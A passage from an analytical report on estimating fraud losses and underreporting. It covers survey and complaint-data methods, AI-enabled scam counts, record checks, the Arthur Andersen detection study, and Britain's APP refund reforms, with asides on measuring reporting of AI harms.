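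The average loss is the weakest part of the estimate. Half of the scams in the survey cost $500 or less, while a few cost tens of thousands of dollars. Only about 300 respondents had personally lost money, and each respondent represented roughly 52,000 adults, so one more respondent with a $300,000 loss would have added more than $15 billion to the national total.

Gallup measured this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the survey's answers and recalculates the average each time. The 95% interval was $33 billion to $114 billion. The true uncertainty is probably wider, at least at the top, because a bootstrap can redraw only losses that somebody in the sample described, and a sample of 300 victims may contain none of the very largest. Very large losses make up much of the total in complaint data. Among older people who reported a loss to the FTC in 2024,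 the 5% who had lost more than $100,000 accounted for 68% of the money.

Gallup's account of its method describes no cap on extreme answers. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, which surveys scam victims in many countries, removes some of them. According to its *Measuring What Matters*, it discards a loss larger than the household's annual income unless the respondent reports taking on debt or gives an explanation that fits the amount. This rule catches errors such as an extra zero, but it could also remove the loss of a pensioner with a small income who lost their life savings and didn't explain. Losses of that kind make up much of the total. A survey should publish its total with and without the extreme answers, so that readers can see how much of it comes from a few respondents.

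Gallup's survey also allows a rough test of the multiplier method, because the same respondents described their losses and said whether the victim had reported the scam. Victims reported about 13% of the scams to federal authorities. Dividing the $15.9 billion reported to Sentinel by 13% gives $122 billion, almost twice the $68 billion that Gallup estimated directly. The worked example predicts an error in this direction. The test is rough because Sentinel also receives complaints from states and Better Business Bureaus, and because only 59 respondents described a scam that had been reported to federal authorities.

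Gallup's total deserves the most weight of those published because it doesn't depend on a guessed reporting rate. It also suggests that the FTC's high estimate is too high. If reports to Sentinel had covered only 6.7% of the money lost in 2025, the total would have been about $237 billion, more than twice the top of Gallup's interval. American consumers probably lose several times what they report, but the evidence doesn't settle whether they lose three times as much or eight times as much.

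### The FBI's first count of AI complaints

Estimates of AI-enabled fraud start from a much smaller number, the $893 million in losses from the FBI's first count of AI-related complaints. PPC Land compares that count with the bureau's totals. The 22,364 AI-related complaints were about 2% of all 1,008,597 complaints, and their losses were about 4% of the $20.877 billion total. The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

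The FBI told The Register, in a statement that Shadow AI Watch quotes, that it identifies these complaints from people's statements and the keywords they use. The count therefore misses victims who did not mention AI, but it can also include scams that did not use AI. Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million, and a complaint about a fake fund could contain the right keywords simply because the fund promised to trade with AI.

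When Gallup asked directly, 12% of victims' households said the scam had involved AI or a deepfake, more than five times the share of complaints to the FBI's IC3 that mention it. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because IC3 also hears from businesses and from people who lost nothing, and some of Gallup's respondents must have guessed. Even so, complainants who aren't asked about AI probably leave out a good deal that they would otherwise report.

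The Consumer Federation of America multiplied the FBI's $893 million by 7.1 and estimated the true cost of AI-enabled crime at $6.3 billion. The $148 billion total already includes this money, because the $893 million is part of the FBI's $20.877 billion, but the federation's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), presents the $6.3 billion as an addition.

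The calculation has a deeper problem. A multiplier for underreporting allows for victims who never complained. It does nothing about victims who complained without mentioning AI. An estimate of AI-enabled fraud has to allow for both:

true AI losses = AI-related reported losses ÷ (share of losses reported × share of those in which the victim mentions AI)

The group multiplied only by 7.1, which in effect set the last term to 100%. The table shows what the FBI's $893 million would imply under other assumptions, all illustrative.

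| Share of losses reported | Every victim mentions AI | Half do | One in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | $6.4 billion | $12.8 billion | $64 billion |
| 30% | $3.0 billion | $6.0 billion | $30 billion |

The true total could therefore be higher or lower than the published $6.3 billion. Nobody has measured either share for AI-enabled fraud, and the range in the table is wider than the range between the FTC's two estimates.

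### Deepfake investment scams

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that investment scams using deepfakes took money from about 850,000 Americans in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025. They reached these figures in two large steps.

The researchers first had to choose which complaints to count. About 4,400 of the roughly 73,000 investment fraud complaints to the FBI in 2025 referred to AI. The researchers thought this was too few, so they used the approximately 62,000 complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud, in which a scammer wins the victim's trust and then steers them to a fake investment. The FBI associates this type of scam with synthetic media. This choice made the starting number fourteen times larger, but it assumes that every one of these scams used a deepfake. Many may have used only text messages and stolen photographs.

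The second step was to multiply by about twenty, because 4.8% of victims in the FTC's surveys had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. That rate fits these scams poorly. The surveys did not cover investment fraud, and the FTC reports a median loss of $100 in the last one, from 2017, while the cryptocurrency complaints of 2025 averaged about $117,000. People who lose that much are surely more likely to complain, and for that reason a multiplier of twenty is too high. But the estimate starts from complaints to the FBI alone, and under 1% of the surveyed victims had told any federal agency, so the multiplier may be too low for that reason.

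Together, the two steps multiply 4,400 complaints that mention AI by about 280, giving 1.24 million victims. That many people could plausibly have been cheated over investments, since Gallup estimated that 15 million adults lost money to scams in 2025, and 19% of the scams in its survey involved an investment opportunity. The implied losses are harder to believe. If the unreported victims lost as much as those who complained, this one type of scam would have cost about $146 billion, twice Gallup's estimate for all scams. Most unreported victims must have lost much less, which again means that reporting depends on the size of the loss.

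Mengesha and colleagues acknowledged these weaknesses and gave the estimate low confidence. They said it was impossible to tell how many of the complaints involved deepfakes, and declined to say whether such scams were becoming more or less harmful relative to the number of attempts. Searching the AI Incident Database did not help them much either, because the 21 matching entries for 2025 could represent anywhere from 23 to 970,166 victims. Some entries describe one person and others a wave of fraud.

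Their multiplier also has no effect on the trend. They used the same one for both years, so the estimated number of victims rose by the same proportion as complaints, about half. The estimated increase is useful only if victims were as likely to complain in 2025 as in 2024.

Anyone who scales up reports of other AI harms will meet the same difficulty, with severity in place of money. A family whose relative died after long conversations with a chatbot is probably much more likely to contact a regulator or a lawyer than someone who lost a week's sleep over one. A single multiplier for both would give a poor estimate of deaths, just as a 4.8% reporting rate from $100 frauds gives a poor one for six-figure losses. A regulator would need to measure how often each type and severity of harm is reported to its own office. Until it has those rates, it should publish the reports it received without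 scaling them up.

### What a complaint form could ask

Reporting rates are expensive to measure, but an agency could improve attribution simply by changing its form. The Consumer Federation of America points out a similar gap in the FBI's data on online platforms. IC3 organises complaints by type of crime, and people rarely say, and often can't, which website or app the scammer used. The group wants the FBI and FTC to publish details of every platform that played a part in a scam. A form could collect evidence about AI in the same way, by asking victims what they saw and heard and leaving the judgement about AI to someone else:

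- Did you hear the person speak or see them on video, and was it live or a recording?
- Did the voice or face belong to a relative, a colleague or a public figure, and have you checked with the real person since?
- Did the scammer claim that the product or investment itself used AI?
- Which app, phone number, account name or web address did the scammer use?
- Can you upload the recording, picture, advertisement or messages?

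Deborah Del Mastro, who heard her daughter's voice on the scammer's call, could have answered the second question without knowing anything about voice cloning. An analyst could record the voice as a probable clone even if she never mentioned AI in her complaint. The third question would separate frauds committed with AI from frauds that only advertise it, which a keyword search may not distinguish.

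Analysts should be able to record that they can't tell whether a scam used AI. The victim of a voice-cloning scam remembers the voice and may have a voicemail, but messages that a scammer improved with a chatbot may be indistinguishable from messages written by hand. Better forms would therefore improve the count of voice clones and deepfakes much more than the count of AI-written text, and an agency should publish the two counts separately.

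An agency could correct its total by checking a random sample of the complaints that do not mention AI for signs of it. Suppose that the FBI had examined 1,000 such complaints from 2025 and found convincing evidence of AI in 50. Applying that 5% to the roughly 986,000 complaints that did not mention AI would add about 49,000 to the 22,364 already counted. The FBI could then estimate that victims had mentioned AI in about 31% of the AI-related complaints it received. It could repeat the exercise each year to see whether a rising count reflected more AI-enabled fraud or only more awareness of it.

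Longer forms lead some people to give up before the end. The FTC cites research by two economists who found that making its reporting website easier to use substantially increased the number of reports. An agency could avoid losing many of these reports by accepting the complaint first and asking the questions about AI afterwards.

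## Studies that start from known frauds: who is missing from the data

A survey can find only victims who know they were defrauded and will say so to an interviewer. Some researchers get around this by starting with frauds they know about from another source, such as a fraudulent company's customer list, and checking how many appear in complaint data or survey answers.

### Customer lists from nine frauds

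When the FTC takes action against a company, it can obtain the company's customer database, which lists people who lost money whether or not they complained. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) compared the databases from nine cases with Consumer Sentinel complaints about the same companies.

| Case | Average loss | Victims | Complaints per 1,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
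| Case B (name withheld) | $40 to $90 | 12.3 million | 0.35 |
| Ideal (payday loan applications) | $30 to $40 | 2.0 million | 0.70 |
| SimplePure (dietary supplements) | $90 | 681,000 | 0.95 |
| WinFixer (computer security) | $60 | 304,000 | 3.5 |
| Platinum (payday loan applications) | $110 | 70,000 | 7.3 |
| PHLG (money transfers to impostors) | $500 | 2,600 | 109 |
| AdvStrategy (business opportunity) | $2,200 | 11,400 | 28 |
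| Guidance (business coaching) | $1,600 to $8,000 | 6,700 | 29 |
| MoneyNow (business opportunity) | $2,800 | 1,800 | 144 |

Together the nine companies had about 15.4 million victims and drew about 9,000 complaints, or one for every 1,700 people.

The table also shows how little evidence supports the 2.0% reporting rate that the FTC used for losses under $1,000. That rate matches the simple average of the first six cases, but nearly all of the average comes from PHLG, where 90% of the complaints went to Western Union or MoneyGram. Without PHLG, the average is about 0.26%, which would raise the FTC's estimate for small losses from $7.7 billion to about $60 billion, and its low estimate for all losses from $31.3 billion to about $84 billion. Gallup estimated losses from scams of every size at $68 billion, so 0.26% is probably too low for small frauds in general.

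### Which areas complain

Raval knew customers' zip codes but not their race. For each area, he could compare complaints per resident with victims per resident, and the case of Ideal shows why he needed both. Ideal bought the details on people's payday loan applications and charged them without providing any service. Majority-Black zip codes had 162% more victims per resident than the national average but only 82% more complaints per resident, so complaints per victim were about 30% below average. Complaints per resident alone might have suggested that people there were unusually ready to complain.

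Raval then fitted a statistical model to 28,604 zip codes. It estimated how complaints and victims each varied with an area's racial make-up, holding constant such things as income, education, age and unemployment. If β_C is the effect of the share of Black residents on complaints and β_V its effect on victims, then going from an area with no Black residents to an entirely Black one multiplies complaints per victim by

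exp(β_C − β_V)

Dividing complaints by victims cancels out anything that raises both equally. The estimated ratio of complaints to victims was 61% lower in an entirely Black area than in one with no Black residents (a factor of 0.39), and 43% lower in an entirely Hispanic area than in one with no Hispanic residents (0.57). Few areas are entirely Black, and the same model implies a fall of about 38% between an area with no Black residents and one that is half Black. The estimated fall for Black residents was at least 49% in every case except PHLG, but it was statistically significant in only six of the nine cases.

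The estimates differ between versions of the paper. The first, from 2016, used only four cases, according to Coughlan's *Comments on “What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior?”* (2016). The figures of 61% and 43% come from a manuscript of October 2018. Consumer Action's *Hardest hit consumers are underreporting fraud problems* (2018) quotes the study's estimates that, relative to their rate of victimisation, heavily Black areas were 44% less likely to complain and heavily Hispanic areas 36% less likely. The final version appeared in a journal in 2020. *Amplifying Consumers’ Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024) summarises it as finding that victims in heavily Black and Latino areas were about half as likely to complain as those in heavily white areas. The direction of the gap is the same throughout, and "about half" is a reasonable summary of its size.

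A gap this large can mislead an agency that uses complaints to decide where fraud is worst. Raval adjusted for it across all of Sentinel's fraud complaints from 2015 by giving more weight to complaints from areas where victims complain less.

| Zip codes | Complaints per resident | Estimated victims per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all Black, compared with no Black residents | 1.3 to 1.4 times | 3.5 times |
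| Almost all Hispanic, compared with no Hispanic residents | about half | 1.1 times |

The last column rests on the assumption that victims of other frauds behave like victims of these nine. Its figures are less certain for Hispanic areas. Raval's follow-up, *Who is Victimized by Fraud?*, used customer lists from 23 cases and found more victims per resident in heavily Black areas but fewer in heavily Hispanic ones.

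### Why the gap exists, and whose gap it is

Raval tested several explanations for the gap. If some victims did not realise they had lost money, or did not know where to complain, the gap should shrink when people lose thousands of dollars. For Black residents it grew from 52% in cases with small losses to 80% in cases with large ones. For Hispanic residents it shrank from 76% to 47%, but remained large. If victims distrusted the government, the gap should be smaller in complaints to the private Better Business Bureaus than in complaints to government agencies. It was smaller for Black residents (51%, compared with 82%) but larger for Hispanic residents (71%, compared with 58%).

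Raval concludes that a broader alienation from society is the most likely cause. He cites surveys in which 39% of white Americans, 16% of Black Americans and 17% of Hispanic Americans said that most people can be trusted. His explanation is plausible, but he reached it largely by ruling out others, and none of the nine cases measured victims' trust. An easier complaint form does not seem to be enough to close the gap. When the FTC simplified its website in October 2020, completed online complaints rose by 28%, but Grosz and Raval found that the increase was, if anything, smaller among Black and Latino consumers.

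Raval compares areas, and the pattern may not hold between individuals. Suppose one zip code is 80% Black and has 3 complaints per 1,000 victims, while another is 10% Black and has 6. These figures could arise because Black victims are less likely to complain than white victims, or because everyone in the first area, Black or white, complains at the lower rate, perhaps because no local organisation helps people complain. An agency could reasonably focus its outreach on the first area either way, but it could not conclude that a particular Black victim was less likely to complain than a white neighbour.

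The FTC's surveys did ask individuals. According to Anderson's abstract, which Public Citizen reproduced, Latino victims were less likely to complain than others, but neither the overall racial and ethnic differences nor the relationship with age was statistically significant. The abstract appears to cover complaints to anyone, including the seller, while Raval counted only complaints that reached Sentinel, so the two results do not contradict each other.

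The pattern varies even among official recipients. *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval, 2019) finds that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which takes complaints about financial products, receives complaints from Black areas at much higher rates than the FTC does. An agency that wants to know whom it is missing therefore has to check its own complaints. Raval included only companies with at least 150 complaints and a completed lawsuit, so the data could not include any fraud that nobody complained about.

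A business that runs an AI system could make the same comparison whenever it knows everyone the system affected. Suppose an airline's chatbot misstates the refund rules for a week. The airline could use its logs to identify each customer who received the wrong answer, then calculate complaints per affected customer by language, region and age. Public AI incident databases can't be used this way because they have no list of the people affected.

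The comparison works only if the harm is about the same in each group. If the chatbot's answers were worse in Spanish, Spanish speakers would have more to complain about, so their complaint rate could look normal even if they were less willing to complain. The airline could weight the complaints as Raval did, but weighting cannot correct for a group that sends none.

### Known victims who say nothing happened

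Researchers can also use lists of known victims to find out how many victims a survey misses. In a record check, they interview people on the list and count how many say they were victims. According to Deevy and Beals, criminologists did this with names from police files while improving the predecessor of the US crime survey, and found that people remembered crimes best within three months.

The AARP Foundation applied the method to fraud. Its interviewers telephoned 723 known victims and 1,509 members of the general public between May and August 2010, according to AARP. Many of the known victims denied ever losing money to fraud.

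| Known victims | Denied losing money to fraud |
|---|---|
| Under 55 | 44.4% |
| 55 and over | 63.1% |
| Lottery fraud, all ages | 70% |

These differences would distort a survey that asked similar questions. If 5% of people in each age group said they had lost money to fraud, the true figures would be about 9% for those under 55 and 14% for those 55 and over. However, if the lottery victims were older than the other victims, the type of fraud may explain some of the difference between age groups.

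Denial also makes survey estimates of the reporting rate too high. If 63 of 100 older victims deny the fraud and 10 of the other 37 told the police, a survey would put the reporting rate at 27%. The true rate would probably be close to 10%, since people who deny a fraud to an interviewer are unlikely to have told the police about it. In the AARP Foundation's study, 25% of victims aged 55 and over had reported to the authorities, compared with 44% of younger ones.

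Both figures may be higher than for victims in general. The foundation's lists came from law enforcement and included both names from fraudsters' client lists and people who had come forward themselves. Someone who has contacted the authorities is presumably more willing to admit the fraud, so denial is probably even more common among victims who never came forward.

AARP's later research found even more denial, but it started from weaker evidence that people had been defrauded. In an earlier survey, AARP had described 26 common scams without calling them scams and asked people whether they had spent money in a similar situation. In 2022 it contacted 890 people who had said yes, without reminding them of their answers. AARP's *8 in 10 Fraud Victims May Not Know They’ve Experienced a Scam* reports that 81% of them said they had not lost money to a scam. Only 16% of those aged 50 and over acknowledged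 a loss, compared with 23% of younger people.

AARP concluded that 20 million Americans may have lost money to fraud in 2021 without realising or admitting it. But nobody had checked that the original payments went to fraudsters. Charity scams were among the most common, and some of those people may have given to a real charity that fit the description. The 81% therefore includes an unknown number of people who had not been defrauded.

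A 2012 FINRA Foundation survey has the same weakness. Of 2,364 adults, 11% had put money into an offer that was probably fraudulent, but only 4% said yes when asked directly whether they had been victims. Deevy and Beals rightly treat this as a test of question wording rather than a record check, because the foundation had no independent list of victims.

A chatbot developer has better records than either organisation, since it may hold the whole conversation. Researchers could take a random sample of users whose logs show signs of a particular harm, such as acting on dangerous medical advice, and a similar sample of users whose logs do not. They would need to read the conversations first, because an automated search would also pick up novelists and people asking on behalf of someone else. They could then ask both groups the same neutral questions about what happened and whom they told. The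 second group's answers would indicate how often people describe a harm that does not appear in their logs.

Interview timing would matter more than it does for most frauds. If Allan Brooks had been interviewed while he still believed in his formula, he would presumably have described a discovery rather than a harm. Researchers should therefore interview people more than once, even though memory fades.

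This research would need users' permission, and those who refused might differ from those who agreed. Researchers would also have to arrange clinical help before contacting anyone who might be in crisis. The developer should supply the records but not choose the sample, because the people in it might have grounds to sue the developer.

### What Arthur Andersen's collapse uncovered

Even without a list of victims, researchers can sometimes estimate how much fraud is hidden if scrutiny suddenly increases for some companies and not for others. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. After Enron's accounting scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for problems. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share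 price falls) also examined these companies more closely.

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 large companies that Andersen had audited in 2001 with 2,404 that it had not. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Since nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, the extra scrutiny could not have deterred it. In each group,

share of companies caught = share committing fraud × share of frauds detected

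If fraud was equally common in both groups, dividing the equation for the other companies by the one for Andersen's former clients cancels the share committing fraud. If the extra scrutiny also exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, their share detected is 1, and the right side equals the share of frauds detected in normal times.

The counts below follow from the totals and ratios that Dyck and colleagues report.

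| Type of misconduct | Former Andersen clients caught | Other companies caught | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor detected | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restated accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud alleged in class actions | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| Accounting enforcement by the US securities regulator | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

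Dyck and colleagues prefer the first two measures, because a new auditor is well placed to find bad accounting but not offences such as price-fixing. Combining the two measures gives a detection rate of 33%, with a 95% interval of 24% to 45%. In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that eventually came to light. Dividing by 0.33 implies that about 10% were committing securities fraud, whether or not it was detected. A 2014 draft by Dyck, Morse and Zingales gave a lower detection rate of a quarter.

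Errors in the two assumptions can bias the estimate in opposite directions. Andersen's former clients probably hid some frauds even from their new auditors. If only 80% of their frauds were detected, the normal detection rate would be about 27%, not 33%, and more fraud would be hidden than estimated. Scrutiny of all companies also rose after Enron, which again makes the estimate of hidden fraud too low. Dyck and colleagues therefore call their figure for hidden fraud a lower bound.

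The estimate is a lower bound only if Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. If fraud had been 50% more common among them, the normal detection rate would be about 50%. Dyck and colleagues found no sign of this in eight measures covering 1998 to 2000. Four counted misconduct that someone had caught, so they could miss fraud that a lax auditor had overlooked. The other four were based on warning signs in the companies' accounts, so they did not depend on anyone having caught the misconduct.

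They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded. The ratio was 1.12 for restatements and 0.98 for enforcement by the regulator, both close to the 1 they expected. For class actions it was 0.63, which was not significantly different from 1 but was based on only 53 cases.

More seriously, the study may not have measured fraud. Restatements make up 168 of the 189 cases behind the 33%, and Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that a restatement is not necessarily a fraud. A nervous new auditor might have insisted on correcting borderline figures that another auditor would have accepted. All four ratios are well below 1, which is strong evidence that much misconduct stayed hidden, but the data don't support an estimate as precise as "one-third of frauds".

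To copy this design for AI, researchers would need scrutiny that increased for reasons unrelated to how much harm a company's system had caused. News coverage usually doesn't meet this requirement. After a newspaper reports that a chatbot reinforced someone's delusions, lawyers and journalists look for similar cases involving that chatbot, but the newspaper may have covered it because it was more harmful than its rivals. A closer parallel would be if a firm that tested AI systems for many hospitals collapsed after a scandal at one of them, and the others had to hire new testers.

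A regulator could create the conditions by choosing at random whom to audit. Suppose 200 hospitals use AI to read scans, and the regulator reviews last year's records at 40 of them, finding a serious error at 12 (30%). Of the other 160 hospitals, 16 (10%) have reported one. Dividing 10% by 30% suggests that about a third of hospitals with a serious error report it unprompted, although with so few hospitals the 95% interval would run from roughly 17% to 65%.

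With random selection, the two groups' error rates should differ only by chance. The regulator would have to review only errors from before it announced the audits, because a hospital that expects an audit may use the system more carefully. The hospitals would also need to have kept the scans and the AI's original readings. Where they had not, reviewers would miss errors, and the true reporting rate would be lower than the estimate.

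## Why victims report or stay silent: interviews, questionnaires and trials

Even victims who know they were cheated often tell nobody. Gallup asked why American households had not reported scams. In 75% of unreported cases, the victim didn't think a report would bring the money back, in 64% the victim didn't think it would stop future scams, and in 58% the victim was unsure where to report.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) asked a similar question in Britain. Authorised push payment (APP) fraud means tricking people into sending a bank transfer themselves. The survey covered 506 people who had lost money this way since November 2024, and 109 of them had not tried to get a refund. Those 109 could give more than one reason for not trying.

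| Reason for not seeking a refund | Share |
|---|---|
| Didn't realise it was possible, or thought the money was gone | 46% |
| The amount was too small | 36% |
| Thought it was their own fault | 32% |
| Didn't know where to seek help | 27% |
| Expected a long, difficult process | 27% |
| Felt embarrassed | 26% |
| Didn't think they had enough evidence | 22% |
| Didn't trust the bank to help | 11% |

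Most fraud losses are small. About 60% of the victims in this survey had lost less than £200. The Office for National Statistics found a similar pattern across all types of fraud in England and Wales, where 70% of incidents involving a loss cost the victim less than £250.

Neither list of reasons includes not knowing about the fraud, because people who don't know about it can't explain why they didn't report it. Reporting delays give some idea of how long victims can remain unaware. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) cites data on 594 investment frauds handled by Refundee, a firm that represents victims. The data suggest that such frauds may take up to 18 months on average to be reported. Other victims know what happened but don't think of it as a crime. The Home Office's *Understanding the cyber crime and fraud victim journey* (2025), based on interviews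 with 56 victims of fraud and hacking, found that people who saw themselves as victims of crime were more likely to report.

Shame is harder to measure. Victims mentioned shame, embarrassment or self-blame in only 13% of fraud incidents in England and Wales, but most of those incidents involved no contact with the fraudster, so the victim had little to feel foolish about. Shame comes up much more in interviews. Sikra et al. interviewed ten victims for *Investigating what promotes and deters Scottish cybercrime reporting* and found that they blamed themselves and were reluctant to report. One person in the Home Office study had lost £24,000 and looked for a lawyer online to avoid telling anyone they knew. For a few others, guilt was a reason to call the police, because reporting let them do something about the damage.

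Some victims also fear getting into trouble. A woman who took a fake job as a secret shopper told Gallup she had worried about criminal charges for her part in the scheme.

The interviews are better evidence of why victims report or stay silent than of how common each reason is. Only eight of the 56 victims the Home Office interviewed had not reported, and nearly all had said beforehand that the crime affected them a fair amount or a great deal. The sample therefore mostly leaves out people who were not much bothered by a small loss, such as £40, who are probably the largest group of non-reporters.

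### Weighing a report

These reasons fit a simple account in which a victim reports to a particular recipient if

*p* × *B* + *D* > *E* + *S*

Here *p* is the chance that the report gets the victim what they want, and *B* is how much that is worth to them. *D* is the satisfaction of doing one's duty or protecting others. *E* is the effort, including finding out where to report, and *S* is the embarrassment and any fear of trouble. All five are the victim's beliefs, which may be wrong.

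Suppose a fraud victim has lost £150. If they expect a 70% chance of a refund from their bank, calling the bank is worth £105 to them. If they expect a 2% chance of getting the money back through the police, calling the police is worth £3. The embarrassment is probably similar in both calls, so it cannot explain why they would call the bank but not the police.

In the British survey, 56% of victims told their bank and 11% told the police. This fits their priorities, since 68% most wanted their money back, while 9% most wanted the fraudster jailed and 6% a police investigation. The 86 people who had lost more than £1,000 were more likely to want punishment or an investigation (35%) and to go to the police (26%).

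Victims also told the Home Office's interviewers that they reported to whoever seemed most likely to repay them. Some assumed the bank would inform the authorities. Victims who believe this see no benefit in reporting the fraud again, and may think they have already done their duty.

However, expected refunds cannot be the whole explanation. According to GAO, American banks generally don't have to refund a payment that the customer was tricked into authorising, and in 66% of the scams in Gallup's survey the victim recovered nothing. In the British survey, only 39% got nothing back. Yet almost the same share told their bank, 55% in America and 56% in Britain. The surveys cover different kinds of fraud, so the match may be partly luck, but many Americans tell their banks even when a refund is unlikely. They may want to stop further payments, or the bank may be the only organisation whose number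 they have.

Habit or trust may also matter. DIGIT reported on a study of 287 cybercrime victims in which Scots preferred to tell their banks, while Italians were more likely to go directly to the police. A quarter of the British victims reported to the platform where the fraud took place, though platforms seldom reimburse victims. Some wanted the advertisement taken down, which was the top priority for 17% of victims.

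Because the formula has five unmeasured quantities, it can fit almost any behaviour after the fact. A better test is to change one quantity and see whether reporting changes too.

### Trials of prompts and forms

The ideal test would randomly assign fraud victims to receive a prompt, a simpler form or a reward, then count how many report. There seems to be no published trial of this kind, and the closest studies each lack something important.

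The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security encouraged employees to use a button for reporting fake emails. They became ten times more likely to report suspicious emails within their company, according to Innovation Growth Lab's *Reporting fake emails*. This suggests that people report far more when it takes one click. But the employees had spotted an attempted fraud and had no loss to be ashamed of. The summary also doesn't mention random assignment.

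The College of Policing lists a trial that randomises fraud victims, with a planned 2,000 to 3,000 participants in England and Wales. It compares letters, a website, a video and phone calls, and measures whether victims protect themselves from further fraud. All participants are already in contact with the police, so the trial cannot show what makes victims report fraud.

The best evidence on how form design affects reporting is still the rise in complaints after the FTC simplified its website. This is a before-and-after comparison of people who had already found the site, so it is weak evidence about victims who don't know where to report.

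A trial of prompts would be cheap. When a customer tells their bank about a fraud, the bank could randomly choose whether to text them a link to the national reporting service. If 11% of victims normally report to the police and the message raised this to 15%, about 1,100 victims in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. British customers made around 438,300 claims for APP fraud in the year to March 2026 (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026), so the banks together receive enough claims for the trial in less than a week.

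### Britain's mandatory refunds

Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims of APP fraud, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. The reform raised *B* and *p* for reports to a bank. The share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%, according to Frontier Economics' evaluation for the regulator.

It is much less clear that victims became more likely to report. In the regulator's July 2024 survey, 53% had told their bank, and a year later 56% had. With samples of about 500, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about three points to a rise of about nine. The earlier survey also asked about frauds from the previous five years, while the later one asked only about frauds since November 2024.

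Frontier Economics found no evidence that victims had become more likely to claim. It pointed out that few people knew about the policy and said that only half of victims seek a refund. The second claim is a misreading of the survey, in which about half of the victims who had *not been refunded* had not tried to get a refund. These 109 people were about 22% of all victims. The point about awareness is stronger, because roughly a quarter of victims had heard of the new rules, and a right can hardly affect the decision to report if people don't know about it.

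A change in the number of claims could reflect a change in scams, in reporting, or in both. The average number of reported scam payments fell by 12%, from about 39,600 a month in 2023 to 34,700 after the reform. If the reporting rate had meanwhile risen from 53% to 56%, the true number of scam payments would have fallen by about 17%. Reported payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly in low-value scams. Frontier Economics attributes part of this rise to fraudsters taking several small payments from one victim, but it could also be that people were claiming for losses they would once have ignored.

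The reform applied to every firm at once, so the evaluation had no control group, but a better comparison may still be possible. Before 2024, many large banks followed a voluntary refund code, and in 2023 they refunded 68% of their customers' losses. Other firms refunded 17%, according to the technical volume by Frontier Economics, which leaves out one bank with its own refund guarantee. If refunds encourage reporting, the reporting rate should have risen most among customers of the firms outside the code. Researchers could test this by surveying victims about which firm they used.

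Refunds can improve the quality of fraud reports even if they don't increase the number. To qualify, customers must report promptly, answer the firm's questions and agree to a report to the police where required. The police condition matters because 51% of victims agreed that they would consider the fraud resolved once they had a full refund, up from 41% in 2024. A refund could make people less likely to go to the police themselves. Asking for consent during the claim gets the information to the police without relying on the victim to contact them separately.

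The 13-month deadline for customers to notify their payment firm may exclude some of the worst cases. Refundee's investment cases suggest an average delay of up to 18 months.

### From Action Fraud to Report Fraud

Britain has also tried to make reporting to the police more worthwhile. In 2022 a parliamentary committee called Action Fraud, then the national reporting service, a "black hole" for victims' reports, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Several of the Home Office's interviewees said they got a crime number and then heard nothing. Action Fraud's replacement, Report Fraud, launched fully to the public on 20 January 2026, according to City of London Police's *Report Fraud launches* (2026). Victims will now receive updates when their information supports an investigation, according to O'Donoghue's *UK police launch 'Report Fraud' service* (2026).

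This may help counter victims' belief that nothing will come of reporting, although it offers nothing new to a victim whose report doesn't support an investigation. Victims in the Home Office study valued updates even when there was no progress.

Early figures are hard to interpret. Action Fraud received 299,046 direct reports from victims in the year to March 2025. Direct reports were 17% higher in the year to June 2026, while the survey estimate of all frauds rose by only about 7%. That would fit a modest increase in the reporting rate, but the later year includes about five months of the old service, and the police temporarily stopped supplying fraud data to the Office for National Statistics during the changeover. Total recorded fraud is even harder to compare, because many reports from the industry body Cifas that used to count only as information now count as crimes.

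### Freezing the money

Quick recovery of funds gives victims a reason to tell the police as well as the bank. In 2,651 cases in 2024, the FBI's recovery team froze $469 million of the $651.5 million at stake, or 72%. These cases involved about $246,000 on average and made up well under 1% of the complaints the FBI receives in a year. The team can act only when the money is still within reach, so an ordinary victim's chance of having their money saved is not 72%. Frozen money still has to be returned to the victim.

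No trial or before-and-after study seems to have tested whether this service leads more victims to complain. It probably affects when victims complain more than whether they do. A victim who knows a transfer can be stopped within hours has a reason to report today, while one who expects only an investigation can wait. The FBI would need to publicise the service to get this benefit, as Britain's little-known refund policy shows.

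### False and trivial claims

British firms found few confirmed lies among APP claims, although rewarding reports could encourage people to invent frauds or send in petty complaints. Firms rejected only 0.2% of claims, worth 0.5% of the money claimed, because they had confirmed that the customer was lying. At least that many claims were false, since a firm has to prove the lie, and a few firms told Frontier Economics that they suspected an increase in false claims. There is also little sign that refunds made people careless. Firms rejected about 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care.

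Claims that fall outside the refund rules are a larger burden. They made up about 136,800 (31%) of the 438,300 claims. Many may still be real frauds, since the rules exclude some payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges. These claims take up the firm's time and the customer gets no refund under the scheme, but they could be useful to an investigator.

British firms may deduct up to £100 from each refund, which discourages small claims. A third of the victims in the survey had lost less than £50, so they would have no financial reason to report to a firm that applied the full deduction. A regulator looking for patterns could then miss a fraud that takes £40 from each of a million people. An agency can avoid this by setting a minimum loss for payment but accepting reports of losses of any size.

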